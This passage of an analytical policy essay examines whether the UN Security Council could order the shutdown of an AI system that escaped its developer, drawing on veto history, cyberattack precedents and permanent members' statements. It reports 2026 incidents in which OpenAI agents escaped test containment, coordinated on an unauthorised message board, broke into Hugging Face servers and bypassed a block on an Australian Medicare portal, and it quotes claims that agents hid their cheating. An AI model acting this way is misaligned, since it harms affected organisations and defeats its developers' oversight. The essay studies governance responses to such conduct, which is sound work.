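According to the record of the UN Security Council's *9616th meeting* (2024), Nebenzia said that the sponsors wanted only to vilify Russia and that the ban on such weapons in orbit had been in force for 57 years. The American ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, asked why a country that followed the rules would refuse to reaffirm them. Nebenzia also objected that the draft would create restrictions found in no treaty. He was right that the call not to develop such weapons went further than the treaty, which forbids placing them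 in orbit. But Russia's own draft, published less than a month later (UN Security Council, 2024), contains nearly the same call. The Russian draft's main addition was the paragraph on weapons of every kind, and the draft failed by the same 7–7–1 vote (UN News' *Second draft resolution on weapons-free outer space fails in Security Council*).

So the legal objection probably wasn't decisive. Russia could accept almost the same duties in a text that did not seem to answer an American accusation. This does not prove the accusation, since an innocent government might also veto a text it saw as an attack on its reputation.

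A permanent member whose company had lost control of an AI system could do as Russia did. It could propose that the resolution cover all dangerous AI, or all military AI, knowing that other permanent members would refuse, and then vote against the narrower text as one-sided. But Russia had no reason to want outside help with its satellites, while a government threatened by its own country's AI system might need other countries to shut down copies within their borders.

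### Attempts to restrain the veto

France proposed in 2013 that the permanent members voluntarily give up the veto when the Council deals with mass atrocities, and in 2015 France and Mexico presented a joint declaration to that effect. More than 100 states have endorsed it, but none of the other four permanent members has. Also in 2015, a group of smaller states launched a code of conduct. Its signatories promise that, while on the Council, they will not vote against a credible draft resolution to prevent or end genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes. More than 120 states have signed, including France and the United Kingdom.

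France and the United Kingdom have signed the code, but they last cast a veto in December 1989, so their promises changed little. China, Russia and the United States have not signed it, and all three have cast vetoes since 1989.

| Year | Drafts vetoed | By Russia alone | By Russia and China | By the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2022 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 2023 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
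| 2024 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2025 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The table includes vetoed drafts but not vetoed amendments. The only draft vetoed in 2021 was the climate resolution, which The Wire counted as Russia's 142nd veto, including Soviet ones. All seven American vetoes in the table concerned Gaza or Palestinian membership of the UN. Russia vetoed two drafts on its own war in Ukraine, which shows that a direct stake does little to stop a permanent member from using its veto.

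On 26 April 2022 the General Assembly adopted resolution 76/262, an initiative led by Liechtenstein, without a vote. The Assembly's president must now call a debate within ten working days of any veto, unless the Assembly is already meeting in an emergency special session on the same situation. The resolution also invites the Council to send a report at least 72 hours before the debate. It came four months after the climate veto and did not cover it, but the Assembly did debate the outer-space veto, and a vice-president speaking for the Assembly's president regretted the Council's failure to agree (United Nations).

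A debate of this kind makes a government defend its veto in front of the whole membership. It cannot cancel the veto, but it may discourage others. No one can count the drafts that would otherwise have been vetoed, but the totals for 2023 and 2024 suggest that the effect is small.

The French and Mexican declaration and the code of conduct would almost certainly not cover an uncontrolled AI system, even one that had killed many people. Genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes are crimes that people commit, and an uncontrolled system acts against the will of the people responsible for it. If a government or armed group used the chaos to attack civilians, the pledges could cover a resolution to stop that attack, but not one to shut down the servers running the system. Governments could write a similar pledge for AI emergencies. That pledge would matter only if the United States and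 China joined, and they have declined to join the existing ones.

Resolution 76/262 would apply, because it covers every veto whatever the subject. The permanent member would have to explain its veto to the General Assembly, which could then make its own recommendations. But the Assembly's president has up to two weeks to hold the debate, and an uncontrolled system could spread a long way in that time.

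## Cyberattacks and the AI agent incidents of 2026

Cyberattacks are the closest thing the Council has dealt with to an uncontrolled AI system, because they too involve software doing harm on other people's computers, often across borders. The Council has discussed them regularly since 2020 but has never determined that one was a threat to the peace. In the summer of 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, broke into the systems of a private firm and an Australian government agency. Neither incident came close to requiring Council action, and in both OpenAI held most of the evidence.

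### From WannaCry to ransomware in hospitals

In May 2017 a program called WannaCry locked the files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and demanded payment to release them. It copied itself from machine to machine without further instructions and disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. A security researcher stopped most of the spread by registering a web address that turned out to work as an off switch. The following month a more destructive program, NotPetya, spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, some of them Russian. The White House later estimated that NotPetya caused more than $10 billion in damage.

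Whoever released WannaCry and NotPetya could not call them back. In that respect the two programs resembled an uncontrolled AI system, although neither could plan or change its methods. The Council adopted no resolution on either. The United States publicly blamed North Korea for WannaCry seven months after the attack, and Britain and the United States blamed Russia's military for NotPetya after almost eight. North Korea and Russia denied responsibility. By the time of these accusations, there was no attack left to stop, and Russia could have vetoed any resolution on NotPetya.

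Georgia seems to have been the first country to complain to the Council about a particular cyberattack. In October 2019 hackers disabled or defaced thousands of Georgian websites and interrupted television broadcasts. In February 2020 Georgia, Britain and the United States blamed Russian military intelligence, and Georgia wrote to the Council. On 5 March Estonia, Britain and the United States raised the attack in closed consultations under "any other business", a slot for matters not on the agenda. Russia denied involvement, and the Council took no action.

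On 29 June 2021, Estonia, which had suffered a wave of cyberattacks in 2007, used its presidency of the Council to hold the Council's first formal meeting on cybersecurity. South Korea organised another high-level debate in June 2024. Neither meeting produced a resolution. Russia has argued that cybersecurity belongs in the General Assembly's working group on information security, much as it argued that climate change belonged in the climate convention.

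In November 2024, the Council discussed ransomware, software that locks files until the victim pays, and particularly its use against hospitals. This was closer to the kind of harm an uncontrolled AI system might cause. WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, told members that these attacks could be a matter of life and death. The American representative accused Russia of letting ransomware gangs work from its territory, which is roughly the case of the unwilling host state. The Council again made no decision.

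The Council's enforcement work has come closest to addressing cyber operations through its sanctions on North Korea. A panel of experts monitoring those sanctions investigated 58 suspected North Korean cyberattacks, worth about $3 billion, on cryptocurrency companies between 2017 and 2023. But the Council had determined that the threat was North Korea's weapons programme, which the stolen money helped pay for, rather than the cyberattacks themselves.

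This record is weak evidence about the Council's legal powers, because the Council never voted down a determination on a cyberattack. It is better evidence about political will. In the best-known cases, the accused government was a permanent member or the damage was over before anyone was accused, and the victims mostly responded by publicly assigning blame, bringing indictments and imposing their own sanctions.

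### The Tallinn Manual on the Council's powers

The Tallinn Manual 2.0 (2017) gives the most detailed guidance on how international law applies to cyber operations. A group of international lawyers wrote it at the invitation of a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia. It is not legally binding and does not represent NATO's official view, but government lawyers use it widely.

Under Rule 76 of the Manual, the Council may use its Chapter VII powers against a cyber operation, and its measures, whether forceful or not, may include cyber operations. The experts noted that the Council had never determined that a cyber operation was a threat to the peace, but they thought its authority to do so was beyond dispute.

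They also thought the Council could make a general determination, before any attack, that certain kinds of cyber operation threaten the peace, such as those against national banking systems or critical infrastructure. They modelled this on the Council's earlier treatment of terrorism and the spread of weapons of mass destruction as general threats. The Council could make a similar determination about AI systems that escape their developers, but it would face the same objections to lawmaking by the Council as Resolutions 1373 and 1540 did.

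The Manual interprets Article 41's reference to interrupting "means of communication" as allowing the Council to order a complete or partial cut in cyber communications with a state or a non-state actor. Although Article 42 refers to action by "air, sea, or land forces", the experts think states may also use cyber capabilities to carry out forceful measures under it, or direct such measures against cyber capabilities. In their example, a state with a nuclear weapons programme has ignored the Council's demands and sanctions, and the Council could then authorise members to disrupt the programme by cyber means.

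An order to disconnect an AI system's servers therefore appears lawful under the Manual's interpretation, once the Council has made a determination. The lawyers had human attackers in mind, but this part of their reasoning doesn't depend on the attackers being human.

### Who establishes the facts

Attributing a cyberattack means tracing it to particular machines, to the people who controlled them, and, if a government is suspected, to the state that directed those people. Attackers complicate this by working through other people's computers and copying each other's tools. In 2015 a group of government experts, including some from all five permanent members, agreed that the apparent origin of an attack in a state's territory may not be enough to blame that state, and that accusations should be substantiated.

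The Council has no investigators of its own for cyberattacks. Article 34 of the Charter lets it investigate any situation that might lead to international friction, and it has sometimes created expert bodies to do so. However, any permanent member can veto their renewal. In 2015 the Council set up a team to identify who was using chemical weapons in Syria. Russia vetoed its renewal in late 2017, after the team had blamed Syria's government for several attacks. In March 2024 Russia also vetoed the renewal of the panel monitoring sanctions on North Korea, which had been the Council's main source of independent reporting on North Korean cyber theft.

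Without such a body, members rely on intelligence that governments choose to share. The best-known example of the risk is the American presentation on Iraq's weapons in February 2003, much of which turned out to be wrong.

The Council doesn't need to know who is responsible to find that a threat exists, as the Ebola resolution showed, but it would still need to know what to switch off and where. With AI, it may also be unclear whether the system was following somebody's instructions. A government caught hacking a rival could claim that a model had escaped, and others might not believe a government whose company really had lost control of one. The best evidence would be the developer's records of what the model was told to do, what it did, and the reasoning it wrote down. Outsiders cannot easily check whether those records are complete.

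### The intrusion at Hugging Face

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps using software tools. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws. It had reduced their usual safeguards for the tests and meant to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents reached the internet anyway and broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The main intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July.

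The agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to, while looking for solutions to test problems, some of which may have had none. OpenAI's models had never correctly solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident. The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained limited private data. Fortune (2026) reported in late July that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

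Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. It could tell that an autonomous agent was responsible but not whose it was, and it had reported the matter to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The company reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), but still did not know which model was behind them.

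OpenAI identified its agents as the source of the intrusion. On 19 July its monitoring flagged unusual activity on its network, where the agents had been extending their access since 13 July. OpenAI began stopping the test runs that day, linked the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, and announced its involvement on 21 July. It later quarantined the model responsible for most of the intrusion.

OpenAI could have acted earlier. In late May, one of its teams noticed that agents were leaving each other messages and reaching the internet when they should not have been able to. The people who handled a related outage in early July did not know how important this discovery was, and the company restarted its cybersecurity tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or did not act on.

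OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August. On the same day METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an outside investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. They confirmed that the agents had used an unauthorised message board to coordinate a hack lasting several days. In a summary of the work, Greenblatt (2026) writes that about 1,200 agents were involved with the board.

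The investigators say that, except where they note it, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. But OpenAI had limited them to examining the period from 7 to 13 July. Fortune (2026) pointed out in September that this excluded the separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators conducting a thorough inquiry to be able to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. A government investigating on the Council's behalf would want at least as much access, and the developer's home state might object to giving it to foreigners.

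### The Medicare statistics portal

The second incident began earlier but became known later. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine in Australia. A portal with statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, blocked some of the information the agent was looking for, and the agent got around the block. In the transcript of his *Press conference* (2026), Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese says that the agent opened both public and non-public files, and that the available evidence showed no wider compromise of the agency's network.

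The harm was small. OpenAI said the information was aggregate health statistics and internal file names, with no evidence of access to patient records. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The National Herald's *Albanese raises concerns with OpenAI over Australian health data access* reported that he also called the incident the first known case of an AI agent getting into Australian government systems without authorisation.

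OpenAI found the incident in a review of past agent activity begun after the Hugging Face intrusion. Its security team had documented it by 12 August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September. Documents tabled in parliament, set out day by day in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), show that the company emailed an address where the public reports security flaws. Staff first saw the email about 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email.

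Albanese made the incident public in New York on 23 September, the day the Council met on AI. According to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026), he said he had told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company had taken "way too long" to notify the government. His government had already closed the portal and moved its data. It responded with a forensic investigation and a review of its own procedures, and had no obvious reason to ask the Council for anything.

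### Whether either incident threatened the peace

Article 39 contains no checklist, but the Council's earlier cases suggest what its members would ask about.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Access to dozens of servers and limited private data | Access to aggregate statistics and internal file names |
| Borders | Both companies are based in the United States | American company, Australian government system |
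| Still active when the victim learned of it | Yes, on OpenAI's own network until 19 July | No evidence of continuing access |
| Home state's willingness to act | Not tested, because OpenAI stopped the runs | Not tested, because nothing was left to stop |

Neither incident would plausibly have supported a determination. Both did far less harm than WannaCry and NotPetya, and the Council did not act on those. The Medicare case was more international, since a company from one country had lost control of an agent inside another country's government system, but the two governments are allies and nobody suggested that the agent was working for the American state.

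The Hugging Face agents met the first part of the definition of an uncontrolled AI system, because they acted against OpenAI's will. They apparently did not meet the second, since OpenAI could stop them once it noticed. For about eight days, though, OpenAI was the only company able to stop the agents and did not know that it needed to. On 16 July, a government that wanted them stopped would not have known whom to ask, and the Security Council would not have known whom to order to shut the system down.

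The most important change needed to make a determination plausible would be the developer losing its ability to end the incident, because copies were running in several countries on machines it did not control and at least one host state refused to act.

The harm would also have to be much greater, probably involving hospitals, electricity or payments in more than one country. The record since 2017 suggests that even harm on that scale would not be enough if the attack had ended before the Council met. Members would have a practical reason to vote if the system were still spreading.

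A smaller incident might qualify if it could start a conflict between states. If the same agent had entered a health ministry's computers in a country hostile to the United States, that government might well have taken it for American espionage. OpenAI's explanation that a research agent had exceeded its task while looking up statistics would have sounded implausible. On the narrow reading of the Ebola resolution, the risk of retaliation could be enough for a determination. The Council would be most useful if it acted while nobody knew who was responsible, but its members would also find it hardest to agree on the facts then.

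The United States could have vetoed a resolution in any of these versions, though it would have had reason not to if its own company needed other countries to switch off the copies.

### How long the company knew first

OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion nine days after it began and said so publicly a day later. In the Medicare case, the company had documented the access within 55 days but didn't write to the Australian government until 84 days after the access. By comparison, the Security Council adopted its first resolution on Iraq's invasion of Kuwait less than a day after the invasion.

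For the first 55 days of the Medicare delay, OpenAI apparently did not know about the incident, so a duty to report would not have helped and only better monitoring could have. A reporting deadline could have removed most of the other 29 days. Australia's handling added nine days. A designated contact point, like those that states have set up under Resolution 1540, could probably have cut that to hours.

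It is also unclear how much the American government knew in July. When The National (2026) asked whether OpenAI had informed federal authorities about the Hugging Face incident, the FBI declined to comment, and neither the White House cyber office nor OpenAI answered before publication. Other Council members could hardly expect to hear of an incident before the developer's home government, which might itself learn of it from the news.

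Some incidents may become public only if outsiders find them. In September researchers reported that OpenAI agents had been leaving messages on a German wiki, and that the messages stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI came to the site. According to Fortune, the researchers inferred that employees had found out and shut the agents down. OpenAI had not announced the episode. The company said it considered the episode similar to cases it had already shared, and that the AI field had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. It promised to produce its own reporting framework.

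On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of its review but did not publish the findings. One recommendation is that the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) by Bot Mutiny, a small website that tracks AI incidents. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* reports that disclosure is still up to the companies, and that OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic told Australia's parliament they would welcome a legal duty to report intrusions by their agents. The government plans to introduce AI legislation in 2027.

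Even under a strict Australian law, reports would go only to the Australian government, and AI has no equivalent of the WHO to warn other governments. The Council would depend on a government choosing to share what a company had told it, and for most frontier models the US or Chinese government would be best placed to learn of an incident.

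## What the permanent members have said about AI in the Council

The Security Council held five formal meetings on artificial intelligence between July 2023 and November 2026, and none appears to have led to a resolution. Speeches are therefore the best evidence of how the permanent members would vote if an AI system escaped control. This evidence is fairly weak, because the speakers were discussing AI in general and did not commit their governments to anything. Still, the permanent members clearly disagree. France and Britain want international rules, while the United States rejects anything that looks like global regulation. China asks for emergency cooperation, and Russia doubts that the subject belongs in the Council.

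### Five formal meetings and a private one

The Council's presidency rotates every month, and the government in the chair can devote a meeting to a subject of its choice.

| Date | Called by | Briefers included |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2023 | United Kingdom | António Guterres; Jack Clark (Anthropic); Yi Zeng (Chinese Academy of Sciences) |
| 19 December 2024 | United States | Guterres; Fei-Fei Li (Stanford); Yann LeCun (Meta) |
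| 24 September 2025 | South Korea | Guterres; Yoshua Bengio (Université de Montréal); Yejin Choi (Stanford) |
| 23 September 2026 | France | Bengio; Sam Altman (OpenAI); Dario Amodei (Anthropic); Clément Delangue (Hugging Face) |
| 24 November 2026 | Latvia | Guterres |

Loss of control came up at the first meeting, although most members were more worried about disinformation, cyberattacks and weapons. According to the United Nations' *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*, Clark warned that AI systems are unpredictable and open to misuse, and that governments could not leave their development to companies alone. Zeng said both near-term and long-term AI would carry a risk of human extinction. According to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*, China's representative said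 the technology should not become a "runaway horse", and the American representative warned against using it to censor or repress people.

The next two meetings dealt more with war. In December 2024 Guterres told members that recent conflicts had become testing grounds for military AI and that governments must avoid combining AI with nuclear weapons, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Use of Artificial Intelligence in Conflicts*. WSOC-TV's *AI's double-edged sword* reports that the September 2025 debate centred on how the Council could help ensure that governments use AI lawfully and to support peace.

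Members have also hosted informal Arria-formula meetings, which do not count as Council meetings. Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) lists one hosted by Albania and the United Arab Emirates in December 2023, on hate speech and disinformation, and one hosted by Greece, France and South Korea in April 2025. On 2 September 2026 the Council held an informal interactive dialogue on practical uses of AI in preventing and resolving conflicts. This format is private and leaves no official record, and there is little public information about who called the dialogue or who briefed.

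Latvia gave its November 2026 debate the theme of resolving conflicts in an era of rapid technological change, according to ETV Bharat's *At UNSC Meet, India Flags Risks Of AI Misuse In Conflicts* (2026). Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that Guterres named three dangers to peace: AI on the battlefield, the spread of falsehoods, and an uncontrolled race between companies and between states. He did not list a system acting against its developer's will, but he did ask governments to agree on common baselines for frontier AI systems and work towards a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, with independent oversight.

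Just before that debate, on 18 November, a new informal expert group of the Council on technology, peace and security met for the first time (Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026)). An informal group cannot take decisions for the Council, but members could use this one to agree in advance on what evidence they would want in an AI emergency.

The United States or one of its allies called each of the five formal meetings. That may be partly why Russia treats the subject as a Western project.

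### One joint statement by four members

No account of these meetings mentions a resolution or presidential statement on AI. A presidential statement is a text that the president reads out on the Council's behalf. It is normally not binding, but all fifteen members must agree to it, so even an elected member can block one. In 2021 the Council recognised technology as a potential "force multiplier" for peacekeeping, but that concerned equipment for the UN's own missions.

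The most specific text on AI from inside the Council is a joint statement of 31 December 2025. Slovenia initiated it on the last day of its two-year term, and France, Denmark and Greece supported it. According to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*, the statement recognises that AI could transform international peace and security and acknowledges that its irresponsible use poses significant risks.

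The joint statement represents only the four governments that signed it. All four were European, and France was the only permanent member among them. Slovenia may not have asked every member to sign, but it probably would have sought a text from the whole Council if it had thought that possible, since one would have carried far more weight. The wording was also mild, and if the Council could not agree on something like this in a quiet week, it would presumably have trouble agreeing in advance on anything that bound developers.

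### What the briefers asked for in September 2026

France held its meeting on 23 September 2026, while world leaders were in New York for the General Assembly. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired it. According to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026), it was the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Altman and Amodei could speak as heads of companies whose agents had broken into outside systems that summer, and Delangue as head of a company those agents had broken into.

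Reuters reported that the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot were also expected to brief the Council, according to Global Times' *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*. Accounts of the meeting mention only Bengio and the heads of the three American companies.

Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI. He told members that AI agents had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and changed their answers to hide that they had cheated. "They took actions that would be crimes if committed by a human," he said. He acknowledged that many people suspect the companies' warnings are a marketing stunt, but said independent experts had confirmed the behaviour. He rejected the companies' claim that competition forces them to hurry, saying they could choose to slow down.

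He asked for a common definition of an AI incident, a shared system for reporting incidents, and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. He also called for governments to license frontier AI. A common definition would help the Council decide quickly whether it faced an escaped system, a criminal using an AI tool, or an ordinary software failure.

Altman said companies should not build a system unless they can provide strong evidence that people can align it with human intentions, monitor it and keep it safe. He wanted common standards for measuring models' capabilities and risks. He also proposed fast, accurate reporting of AI incidents and secure channels for governments, critical infrastructure operators and technical experts to warn each other about new weaknesses.

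Amodei told members that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole". He worried that people could use AI to develop biological weapons and that AI's abilities could grow faster than developers could control them. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), he suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also asked for ways to check that states keep their commitments, common tests for misuse and loss of control, and a system for notifying other countries of incidents that matter for global security.

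Delangue wanted the law to require companies to share full traces of what their agents do. He was more worried about unequal access to AI than about powerful AI itself, and he objected to science-fiction imagery that frightens the public. He recommended open-source tools, which his company, Hugging Face, distributes on its platform. He told members that the company had defended itself with a Chinese AI model because comparable American tools came with more restrictions. This matters for the Council because a broad order, such as one to cut all network connections between two countries, might stop an AI system from spreading but could also take away the tools that victims were using against it.

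All four briefers supported better incident reporting, which would address the weeks of silence after OpenAI's agent entered the Australian portal. In the published accounts, none of them asked the Council to determine that a threat to the peace existed or to issue any orders. Most of what they wanted would need treaties, national laws or technical standards. The company heads also had some interest in the form of the rules, since one set of international standards would be easier for them to follow than many national ones.

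### France's argument and the gap in Article 39

France justified discussing AI safety in the Council by arguing that AI makes dangerous expertise in cyber operations, biology and chemistry easier to obtain, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). That is a sound reason for the Council to take an interest, given its history of dealing with weapons in private hands, but it concerns people misusing AI and doesn't explain why a system that nobody is directing would threaten the peace.

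An unnamed European diplomat came closer to such an explanation the day before the meeting, saying in The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings the technology could slip beyond* that the main question was whether algorithms interacting with each other could one day trigger a war. This resembles the narrow reading of the Ebola resolution, in which a disaster threatens the peace because it may lead to fighting. The diplomat's example would not cover a system that disabled hospitals in several countries without making war more likely.

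*The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict*, a paper from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, finds that the implications of AI for determining a threat under Article 39 "remain underdeveloped". It lists this as one of five gaps in how the Council deals with AI. The others are that the Council has no regular access to technical expertise on AI, rarely considers AI consistently in its work on particular countries, struggles to establish who is responsible for AI-enabled harm, and uses AI less itself than the rest of the UN does.

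The Council has the power to act. The Tallinn Manual treats its authority over cyber operations as beyond dispute, and the Council called Ebola a threat to international peace and security without needing a culprit. But its members have no shared view of how much harm, in how many countries, would make an uncontrolled AI system such a threat, so the first government to request a determination would have to argue the point from the beginning while the system was still spreading.

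The researchers think that a new Council body or agenda item on AI would need a consensus that the permanent members do not have. They recommend adapting existing arrangements instead, by holding regular briefings on AI and clarifying how AI relates to Article 39. Regular briefings look achievable, and the new expert group is a step towards them. Clarifying the link to Article 39 would be much harder, because a statement that certain kinds of AI behaviour threaten the peace would be general and permanent, like the climate draft that Russia vetoed. Members would find it easier to discuss a few hypothetical cases in private, without keeping a record.

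The paper also suggests that the Council's debates are helping to form customary international law, which grows out of what states do and what they accept as legally required. Repeating phrases such as "meaningful human control" at Council meetings may make it politically harder for a government to oppose the idea. But when permanent members reject new rules at those meetings, they create evidence that no such rule exists, so a customary rule seems likely to form slowly, if at all.

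### The United States rejects a global scheme

Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, replied for the United States in September that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He said the Council and similar bodies should share best practices so that each country can build its own expertise, and not set up "a global regulatory scheme" (The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*). President Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that the United States "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI. He promised to encourage the technology and have the Department of Justice watch it closely.

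The United States was more interested in international cooperation under President Biden. His Secretary of State, Antony Blinken, chaired the December 2024 meeting, where Britain's deputy ambassador, Kariuki, thanked the United States for its international leadership in governing AI (*AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*). American positions on climate and on WHO also changed with the president, so the position Kratsios stated for this administration may not hold under the next.

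These statements do not rule out an order to shut down a particular system. Such an order would not regulate anyone after the emergency, and Kratsios accepted that governments should cooperate on expertise. The statements suggest that the United States would reject a draft that created inspectors, set safety standards or put lasting duties on developers, but might accept a short one with an end date. Whether the administration would tolerate the precedent is less clear. A government that fears a "drift" may object to the first step because of what could follow, as Russia did over climate.

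### China asks for emergency response, but not for blocs

At the same meeting, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation (Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026)). Emergency response is the permanent members' request closest to what the Council would have to organise if a system escaped. In a late October debate on new technology at sea, Fu urged states to deal with the risk of losing control of autonomous systems, along with cyberattacks and data breaches, according to El Balad's *الصين تحذر من مخاطر إساءة استخدام التقنيات الناشئة على الأمن البحري*.

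Much of what China says about AI in the Council is aimed at American technology policy. In September Fu criticised exclusive "small circles" that force countries to take sides, and attempts by certain powers to monopolise technology, which he thought would harm smaller countries and leave the world with incompatible standards (etnet's *【ＡＩ】中國常駐聯合國代表傅聰：堅持AI發展與安全並重，不應政治化* (2026)). He had similarly told members in December 2024 that AI was not a cake for a small group of people and that a few countries should not decide how the world governs it (Zhang (2024), *China’s envoy*).

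At the November 2026 debate, Fu wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing technology worldwide. He also warned against defining national security too broadly (El Balad's *الصين*). "The UN" need not mean the Security Council, which is an awkward place for a government that objects to rules made by a few. China may well want the General Assembly rather than the Council to discuss rules, which would still leave the Council free to deal with an actual emergency.

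On this evidence, China would probably support a narrow resolution that affected countries had asked for, especially if the system was American. It would be more suspicious of a draft written by the United States and its allies, so it would help if a developing country that had suffered damage were the first sponsor. Fu's warning about national security seems aimed at American export controls, but Chinese diplomats could also use it to oppose a determination that AI threatens the peace. They would have most reason to do that if the system came from a Chinese company. All of this is inference, because no Chinese representative seems to have told the Council how China would vote on an escaped system.

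### Russia and the question of whose hands

Russia has been the most openly opposed to discussing AI in the Council. In September 2025 its deputy ambassador, Dmitry Polyanskiy, called the discussion premature and not useful. He complained that the Council had an unnatural tilt towards Western countries, which might try to impose their selfish approach on everyone else (TASS's *Гонка ИИ может нести экзистенциальный риск для человечества*). Counting South Korea, seven of the fifteen members at the time were indeed Western states or close American allies, a much larger share than in the UN as a whole. But those seven could not pass a resolution on their own, and Russia has a veto.

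Polyanskiy wanted other UN groups, including the working group on information security and the experts on autonomous weapons, to handle the military side of AI. Those groups may be better places to negotiate rules, but neither can order a government to switch off a data centre.

Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, put the legal objection more directly in the October 2026 debate on technology at sea, saying that scientific and technical progress is not in itself a threat to international peace and security and becomes one only in the wrong hands (Mosregtoday's *Небензя*). He also saw no convincing reason for new preventive limits on military AI. In November he said that the UN Charter and existing international law remained as relevant as ever (TASS's *Pillars of international security remain relevant despite technological changes*). Ivanov's *Нейросети могут убивать* quotes him as saying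 that everything depends on how people use new technologies and for what purposes.

An uncontrolled AI system does not fit this principle easily, because it is in nobody's hands. Russia could conclude that there is no threat to the peace until someone shows that a person or government is behind the system. Or it could argue that the wrong hands were those of the developer that let the system escape. The second argument would let the Council determine that a threat exists, but it would lead to a dispute about blame, most likely with the United States.

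Russia hasn't dismissed the danger, though. In the same 2025 speech, Polyanskiy said a race to expand a technology that nobody fully understands or controls could be an existential risk, much like an arms race. Vzglyad's *Небензя* (2026) reports that the foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, has said Russia is ready to discuss international rules on AI.

These statements suggest that Russia would be the most likely of the five to contest a determination, at least while the damage was outside Russia. It would have a strong reason to drop its objection if the system reached Russian banks or power stations. It might also propose a rival draft resolution that blamed the emergency on the American race for AI, which the United States would very likely veto.

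### Britain, France and the elected members

Britain and France would almost certainly vote for a resolution on an uncontrolled system, and one of them would probably draft it. At the September meeting, Barrot called for an international framework to regulate AI. Britain's Foreign Secretary, Ed Miliband, told members that governments could not leave it to companies to prevent a disaster. In *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, 2026), he asked for rigorous testing of frontier models, more government visibility into what the companies are doing, and stronger defences for critical infrastructure. He also called for a "single set of global principles and standards" and said that Britain would put AI at the centre of its 2027 G20 presidency.

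Britain and France might ask for too much. A draft from either that used the emergency to introduce testing rules or a permanent reporting duty would give the United States a reason to object, which a plain shutdown order would not do. Britain might avoid this mistake. Miliband also described its AI Security Institute as working "hand in glove" with the United States and the leading developers, so Britain would probably show a draft to Washington first.

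A resolution needs the votes of at least four elected members, even if all five permanent members support it. Greece has been among the most ambitious elected members on AI. In September 2025 its prime minister, Kyriakos Mitsotakis, told the Council that it "must rise to govern the age of AI", as it had once risen to the challenge of nuclear weapons. Greece would presumably vote for an emergency resolution and might support a general one.

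Somalia's president, Hassan Sheikh Mohamud, warned at the same debate of "digital colonialism", the risk that poorer regions could come to depend on technology others control. A government with that concern might well vote to stop a dangerous system, but it could reasonably ask who would restore the hospital records or mobile payments that a shutdown interrupted, and whether rich countries would get their services back first. Greece's and Somalia's terms on the Council both end in December 2026, so they may not have votes in a later emergency.

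Algeria's foreign minister, Ahmed Attaf, said that only 10 of the African Union's 55 members had adopted the regulations they needed for AI. Algeria has since left the Council, but if the Council ordered every state to disconnect servers, some governments would still have no law allowing them to do it.

### Whose companies and whose machines

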